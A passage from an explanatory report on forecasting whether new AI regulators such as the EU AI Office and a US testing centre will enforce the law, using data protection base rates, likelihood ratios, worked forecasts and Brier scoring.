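| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | July 2021 |
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | November 2019 |
| Indonesia | October 2022 | Not by October 2024 | October 2024 |
| India | August 2023 | Not by November 2025 | May 2027 (planned) |

South Africa's regulator had members in post for more than four years before it could enforce most of the law, because the president did not bring the main sections into force until 2020 and companies then had another year to comply. The regulator issued its first fine, 5 million rand (about $270,000), in July 2023, almost ten years after parliament passed the law. It fined the country's justice ministry, so the case showed little about whether it could enforce the law against a large company.

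Kenya was much faster. Its law applied almost immediately, its first commissioner took office a year later, and the authority fined the phone maker Oppo about two years after that. The fine was only 5 million shillings, or about $40,000.

Indonesia's law gave companies two years to prepare, but the government had not formed the data protection authority when that period ended. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* lists Indonesia among the countries that have since introduced such an authority. India's law left the starting date to the government, which published the necessary rules in November 2025 and gave companies another 18 months to meet most of their duties.

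Who sets the starting date is therefore a useful signal. A government can't quietly postpone duties whose starting date is fixed in the law, but it can still neglect the authority, as happened in Indonesia. If ministers set the date, a forecaster should expect a delay of several years unless they have already published the rules or appointed a head of the authority.

Membership of international networks of regulators is much less useful for predicting which authorities will enforce the law, because nearly all of them join. Greenleaf found that 105 of the 120 established authorities had joined at least one network, and saw this as a sign of vitality.

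### Italy's case against OpenAI

Data protection authorities acted against AI companies well before any AI authority could. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The EU AI Office would not have enforcement powers for another 40 months.

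On 11 April the authority set conditions for lifting the ban, and ChatGPT returned before the end of the month. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training. It also introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. This is hard to prove because other European authorities were also opening investigations, but the timing strongly suggests that the ban mattered.

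The fine was less successful. The Garante began penalty proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante kept the breaches it considered already complete and referred the continuing ones to Ireland. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. A judge suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

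On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. It held that the Garante could lawfully open the case but had to hand all of it, including the part about completed breaches, to Ireland once Ireland became the lead authority. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The court therefore did not rule on the quality of the Garante's evidence. Under its ruling, a company can change its regulator during a case by establishing itself in another country.

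OpenAI's move probably disrupted other national investigations too. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had opened investigations in 2023, but at the time of the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum could find no other final decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT. An AI company would find it harder to use this tactic against the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models wherever in the EU they are based.

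Data protection authorities have continued to get faster results from orders and negotiations than from fines. In June 2024 Ireland's commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently. The commission still opened an inquiry into X's training of AI models in 2025. Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. These cases suggest that a forecaster should give a new AI authority a much higher chance of changing a product within a year than of winning a contested fine within five years.

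A few days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine, even though it agreed with most of the data protection authority's findings about the breaches. The authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice had confirmed in December 2023, more than two years after the fine, that the GDPR allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The AI Act sets the same condition for fines on model providers. If the AI Office's first decision against a provider documents the breach thoroughly but contains little analysis of fault, the fine is less likely to survive an appeal.

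## Combining the signals into a forecast

A usable forecasting question has a closing date, a source that will settle it and a clear yes-or-no answer. A forecaster who predicts that an oversight body "will be effective" may never learn whether the prediction came true, because in 2030 two people could agree on every fact about the EU AI Office and still disagree about whether it is effective.

### One question for each stage

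The six stages supply events that fit this description.

| Stage | Question | Source that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founded | Will the United States enact a law creating an AI Safety Board by 31 December 2028? | Congress's public record of new laws |
| 2. Operating | Will the American testing centre have a permanent director on 30 June 2027? | Commerce Department announcements |
| 3. Powers in force | Will a British minister or regulator have a legal power to require tests of AI models on 31 December 2028? | The UK's official legislation database |
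| 4. First compulsory step | Will a Finnish authority confirm by 31 December 2027 that it has ordered a company to supply documents under the AI Act? | The authority's website or annual report |
| 5. First binding order or penalty | Will the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act by 31 December 2028? | The Commission's press releases |
| 6. Penalties repeated and upheld | Will the EU's courts have upheld AI Act fines on two large model providers, with no further appeal possible, by 31 December 2036? | The Court of Justice's case database |

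A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create the AI Safety Board. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the board would sit within the Commerce Department and that civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. Finland is a good place to look for an early compulsory step because it was the first member state with fully operational AI Act powers, on 1 January 2026 (VinciWorks, *AI regulation in Europe*). The question about Finland requires public confirmation because regulators often keep demands for documents confidential.

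A forecasting question needs an official source because false reports circulate. *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), a newsletter, described three Commission fines on 14 February 2026, totalling €18.4 million, over missing documents for high-risk AI systems. The rules for those systems did not yet apply, so the Commission could not have imposed the fines.

It also helps if a forecasting question names the law. *Will the EU impose a DMA fine in Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered fines under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission fined X that December, but under the Digital Services Act, so the fine did not count. It would have counted if the question had covered any EU fine on a technology company.

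### Rewriting a bad question

*Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* is a market on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money. It covers enforcement actions against a frontier AI lab in 2026. Under its rules, a formal request for information is enough, although most readers would take the title to mean a fine or an order.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The answer to the market's question may therefore already be yes, although no lab has received a penalty. Traders could still dispute whether a letter titled "Simple request for information" is formal. One trader also asked which of five Chinese companies count as frontier labs.

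A better version would be:

> Will the European Commission announce before 1 January 2029 that it has fined a provider of a general-purpose AI model under Article 101 of the AI Act? A Commission press release settles the question. A fine counts even if the provider appeals. Information requests, investigations, commitments and fines under other laws do not count.

This version of the question doesn't need a definition of "frontier", and a letter cannot resolve it. It still covers only one way of enforcing the law, so a forecaster should also ask whether the Commission will issue any binding decision, including an order or a set of binding commitments.

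### The method in six steps

1. Choose two or three reference classes, and write down why each one fits before looking up how its cases turned out.
2. Take the base rate from each class and settle on a starting probability.
3. Adjust that probability for what is known about this particular body.
4. Estimate the answer again by a different method, such as multiplying the chances of each step that has to happen. If the two results are far apart, look for the reason before averaging them.
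5. Record the probability, the date, the reasons and the news that would change it.
6. Update when such news arrives, and also every few months, because a long silence from a regulator is evidence too.

The third step uses likelihood ratios, which compare how often a signal appears in bodies that became effective and in those that did not. The formula is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂ × …

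The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 25 percent gives odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

Suppose the record of older regulators gives a new authority a 25 percent chance of reaching stage 6 within eight years. It then makes its first compulsory demand within six months. If 60 percent of effective regulators did this and 30 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds rise to 0.67 and the probability to 40 percent. A year later, a minister dismisses the authority's head for pursuing a large company. If this happened to 5 percent of effective regulators and 20 percent of the others, the ratio is 0.25, and the probability falls to 14 percent.

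The formula lets a strong signal offset a weak one, so it does not suit a body without legal powers. The forecaster has to estimate separately the chance that such a body will gain those powers, as in the second forecast below.

### Counting budget and staff once

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each signal adds new information. Budget and staff mostly provide the same information, because a regulator spends much of its budget on salaries.

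Suppose 60 percent of effective regulators have a large budget, compared with 20 percent of the others, and the same is true of a large staff. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A forecaster who starts at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, and counts both signals gets odds of 1/3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a 75 percent chance of success.

The correct ratio for staff is calculated only among regulators that already have a large budget. If 90 percent of the effective regulators in that group have a large staff, and 75 percent of the ineffective ones do, the ratio is only 1.2. The odds are then 0.33 × 3 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the probability is 55 percent, so double counting added 20 percentage points to the forecast.

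Other signals overlap in the same way. A head's resignation, a vacant post and a halt in publications may all have the same cause, as they could at the American testing centre. Forecasters can guard against this overlap by grouping signals by cause and using the most informative one from each group.

### Which signals deserve the most weight

The table ranks signals by how much they should move a forecast. The likelihood ratios are judgements informed by research on older regulators, because nobody has measured them for AI oversight bodies.

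| Signal | Strength of the evidence | When it appears | How easily a government can fake it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts uphold a penalty on a large company | Very strong, since it is close to the outcome itself | Usually after four years or more | Very hard | 5 or more |
| The body can impose its own penalties, which stay in force during appeals | Fairly strong, from telecoms cases | At founding | Hard, but a later law can take the power away | 2 to 3 |
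| Technical and legal staff are in post, and there are enough for each company | Fairly strong, mostly from financial regulators | Years 1 to 3 | Fairly hard | 2 to 3 |
| The head decides an important case against the government's wishes and keeps the job | Moderate | Years 2 to 5 | Hard | About 2 |
| Top posts stay empty, or the head loses the job after a dispute | Moderate | At any time | Hard to hide, though the reason may be unclear | 0.3 to 0.5 |
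| The body makes a compulsory demand within six months | Weak, since few slow starters are available for comparison | First year | Easy | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| The law gives the body strong formal independence | Weak between countries, better within one | At founding | Easy | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| The government sets the body up late | Weak, since almost all governments are late | Before work begins | Easy to avoid by naming an authority on paper | 0.8 to 0.9 |
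| The body joins international networks | Very weak, since nearly all bodies join | First year | Very easy | About 1 |

Most signals available in the first year are easy to fake. The main exception is whether the body can impose penalties itself, which anyone can check in the statute. Forecasts about new bodies should therefore usually stay close to the base rate until there is evidence about staff and leadership.

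### Forecast 1: an AI Office fine by the end of 2028

The Commission's two recent platform laws suggest a high starting probability of a fine on a model provider by the end of 2028. Both led to a first fine within 29 months of the Commission's powers taking effect, and the AI Office will have had its powers for 29 months by then, counting from August 2026. Two cases are too few to justify certainty. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75 percent.

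Individual cases suggest a lower probability, since only 31 percent of the early platform cases led to a fine within two years. But the AI Office could open several cases, and a fine in any one of them would be enough. A starting probability of 50 percent, or odds of 1, is roughly midway between the two rates.

Three signals justify adjusting the forecast. The Office sent its first information requests quickly, but this warrants a ratio of only 1.1 because the Commission also started quickly under both platform laws. The Office's small staff warrants a ratio of about 0.7. Legal doubt warrants about 0.6, because the first cases will probably concern incidents during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

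1 × 1.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.46, or a probability of 32 percent

American threats of retaliation get no separate ratio because the Commission also faced them under the platform laws, so the base rates already include some of their effect. Official promises do not change the estimate either. Bot Mutiny reports that Henna Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps", but she would probably have said so whatever the Commission intended.

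The second method is the earlier calculation. It multiplied an 80 percent chance of a formal case by a 40 percent chance that a fine follows, which also gave 32 percent. Both methods rely on the same platform cases, so their agreement is weaker support for the estimate than agreement between independent methods would be.

The choice of reference class affects the forecast more than any of the signals. With the same ratios, a starting probability of 31 percent would give a forecast of 17 percent, and one of 75 percent would give 58 percent. Neither starting probability deserves full weight, so a reasonable forecast is 30 percent, with a range of 20 to 45 percent. The chance of any binding decision, including commitments like TikTok's, is higher, perhaps 50 percent.

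### Forecast 2: power to compel for the American centre

The question is whether, by 31 December 2028, a statute will let the American testing centre, or a renamed successor with the same main functions, require companies to provide information or access to models, or to obey its orders. The House bill to put the centre into law would not meet this condition. It would require the Commerce Department to appoint a director within three months (House Science Committee, 2026). Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew a funding amendment that would have authorised $100 million a year.

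On 23 July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the broader bill they had been drafting, the FRONTIER Act. It would create strong federal powers but would not give them to the centre. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the Secretary of Commerce could order developers to suspend or restrict their models, including those they use only internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write most of the rules. An earlier draft gave most of the Under Secretary's duties to the centre's director and authorised $100 million a year for three years. The introduced version does not mention the centre or authorise any money for the new office.

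The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also leave much of the checking to private organisations licensed by the Under Secretary. They would assess developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the main rules, which is barely enough time to recruit staff.

Other proposals name other bodies. The Schatz-Warner bill would create its own board. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. These principles may give the centre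 a better chance.

The closest available base rate comes from two British bodies that waited for promised powers. Those cases imply an 18 percent chance of a law within two years, or odds of 0.22. Bills from both parties and the AI incidents of summer 2026 together warrant a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

White House opposition deserves a weight of about 0.7. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats in mid-November. If every member votes, Democrats would need about five Republican senators to end a filibuster, and about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a veto.

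0.22 × 2.5 × 0.7 = 0.385, or a probability of 28 percent

The chance that any federal body gains enforcement powers is 28 percent. If the centre has a 35 percent chance of being the one Congress chooses, its own chance is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 10 percent.

Estimating the chance of each legislative step gives a similar answer. There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that both chambers pass a bill with compulsory powers, and a 60 percent chance that it then becomes law, with or without the president's support. Multiplying these by the same 35 percent gives about 8 percent. A forecast of 10 percent, with a range of 4 to 20 percent, seems reasonable. It is lower than the 15 percent estimated from the centre's own prospects because the leading bills give the powers to other bodies. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes of leadership and staff have affected the centre's independence.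 The answers could persuade legislators either to strengthen the centre or to choose another body.

### Forecast 3: a binding decision by a typical national authority

Forecasters need to define a "typical" national authority before they can predict what it will do. One approach is to pick one of the 27 EU member states at random and ask whether, by 31 December 2028, any of its market surveillance authorities will issue a decision under the AI Act ordering a named company to change or withdraw an AI system, or to pay a penalty.

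The starting probability comes from data protection authorities, about three quarters of which had imposed at least one fine within roughly 21 months of the GDPR taking effect. That gives odds of 3 to 1. But most of those authorities had enforced earlier privacy laws for years. AI authorities lack that experience, and many countries designated theirs late. These differences justify multiplying the odds by about 0.4. The postponed rules justify multiplying them again by about 0.5. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* shows that most duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, so national authorities will have little more than a year to enforce them before the question closes.

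3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, or a probability of 38 percent

The alternative method starts with the authority's legal powers. There is perhaps a 75 percent chance that a randomly chosen state will have authorities with full powers by the end of 2027, and perhaps a 45 percent chance that such a state will issue a binding decision by the end of 2028. Multiplying these gives 34 percent, so the forecast is about 35 percent, with a range of 20 to 50 percent.

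If each state has a 35 percent chance of issuing a decision, we would expect nine or ten to do so, and at least one almost certainly will. Because states share the same rules and delays, the chance that a majority will is perhaps 15 percent, compared with about 5 percent if they acted independently. A headline about whether "national authorities" will enforce the Act could refer to any of these outcomes.

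Most early decisions will probably concern small companies. An order to withdraw an AI toy from sale would count, but it would be little evidence that the authority could confront Microsoft. If the question covered only companies with annual turnover above €1 billion, a forecast of about 12 percent would be better.

| Forecast | Estimate and range | News that would raise it | News that would lower it |
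|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office fines a model provider by the end of 2028 | 30% (20–45%) | Formal proceedings by March 2027, preliminary findings of a breach, or money for the 38 extra posts | No formal case by April 2027, a settlement through commitments, or a court ruling that the Act excludes testing |
| American centre gains power to compel by the end of 2028 | 10% (4–20%) | A bill that names the centre and passes one chamber, or White House support for compulsory testing | A law that gives the powers to another body, or the centre's closure |
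| Randomly chosen member state issues a binding decision by the end of 2028 | 35% (20–50%) | Several national orders in 2027, or more completed designations | A second postponement of the high-risk rules |

A forecaster can check whether planned updates are consistent with today's estimate. If the Commission opens a case by the end of March 2027, the forecast of a fine should rise to about 40 percent. If it does not, the forecast should fall to perhaps 5 percent, since little time would remain. With an 80 percent chance that a case opens by then, the weighted average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or 33 percent, which is close to today's estimate. If the average were much higher, the forecaster should raise today's estimate or lower the figures used in the average.

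### What other forecasters predict

Few public forecasts cover the same events. Forecasters on Manifold gave a 63 percent chance of an AI Act enforcement action, more than twice the 30 percent estimated above for a fine. The two numbers are compatible because a letter can settle the Manifold question and that question covered only the period to the end of 2026.

Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) asked whether the Commission would designate a model as having systemic risk by the end of 2025. Six weeks before that deadline, 85 forecasters put the chance at 35 percent. The forecast is weak evidence about fines, because a designation places duties on a company without accusing it of wrongdoing.

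Old forecasts about American legislation are a better comparison. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the United States would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before January 2026, according to a list of related questions beside *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). A similar list beside *Passing of the AI Act* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) shows 2 percent. Those forecasts covered about 80 days. At the same daily rate, the chance over the 25 months to the end of 2028 would be between 9 and 17 percent. The 28 percent estimate for any federal body is higher, even though that question is narrower, so it depends heavily on the incidents and new bills having changed politicians' behaviour, and a reader who doubts that they have should use a lower number.

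Some prediction markets have too few traders to be informative. Manifold's *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider* showed a 26 percent chance of a privacy fine above $100 million by the end of 2026, but only one person had traded on it. Elections attract far more attention. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*, reported that traders on Kalshi expected a Democratic sweep of Congress, which then happened. That single success is little evidence about markets where almost nobody trades.

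Older questions about institutions also show how wording can spoil a comparison. Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, which was about an agency to oversee the AI Act, stood at 32 percent. The EU then created the AI Office, which does much of that job but is part of the Commission and not legally an agency. Surveys of AI experts are little help either, because most are about when AI will reach a certain ability and few are about what a particular regulator will do.

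### Measuring accuracy with the Brier score

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), 33 forecasters put the chance at 62 percent. Parliament did endorse the mandate, so the score is (0.62 − 1)², or 0.144. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

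A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who correctly assigns 30 percent to many events would average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. It therefore takes dozens of questions to distinguish skill from luck. A good score is also less impressive if the question was easy. Metaculus forecasters finished at 99 percent on whether the AI Act would regulate foundation models, which scores 0.0001 if taken at face value, but by then the answer was nearly certain.

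In the best-known study of political forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts and found that the experts did worse than simple statistical rules. But in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that some amateurs were consistently accurate. Short training in methods such as using base rates improved accuracy, as did combining several people's forecasts.

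Most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and Tetlock's earlier data suggest that accuracy falls towards chance at horizons of around five years. Forecasts for the end of 2028 are probably within the useful range, but forecasts that a body will reach stage 6 in the mid-2030s are much less reliable. Little direct evidence exists on how accurately people forecast regulators' behaviour. A forecaster could produce some by giving each of the 27 member states a separate probability and scoring the forecasts in January 2029.

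### Objections to forecasting these bodies

These forecasts rest on few comparable cases. The base rate for the AI Office depends on two platform laws and 13 early cases, and the one for American powers on two British bodies. No calculation can make up for such small numbers, and a result such as 32 percent can look more precise than it is. But a legislator or a company's lawyer who refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide what to do, and will probably rely on an unstated guess. A written estimate with a wide range lets others see which assumption they disagree with.

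AI also changes faster than agencies do. Many of the delays that determine when a regulator acts, such as the time a company has to reply and a court's timetable, have little to do with technology, so base rates for them should remain fairly reliable. Base rates for detecting a breach may be less reliable, because a model in 2028 could be much harder to test than one in 2026. A sudden disaster caused by AI could also lead a legislature to act within months. Forecasters should therefore keep their ranges wide and review their estimates more often than they would for a telecoms regulator.

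Governments may also start acting to improve their results on the indicators that forecasters use. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If a ranking rewarded the number of fines, an authority could improve its position by issuing hundreds of small ones. A government could also inflate its count of technical staff by relabelling policy advisers. Forecasters can reduce these distortions by giving more weight to events that a government can't arrange alone, such as a court judgment, and by checking job descriptions as well as staff totals.

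The most troubling objection is that a forecast of failure could help to cause it. A finance ministry might ask why it should fund an office that has only a 30 percent chance of fining anyone, and a company that reads the same forecast might spend less on compliance. Keeping the forecast secret would not solve this, because large companies can pay lawyers for their own estimates. Publishing forecasts for different budgets would be more useful. If the AI Office filled its 38 extra posts early enough to remove the disadvantage of its small staff, the ratio for staff would rise from 0.7 to 1, and the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 would rise from 32 to about 40 percent. The new figure is also a judgement, but the ministry can use it to estimate what the money would buy.
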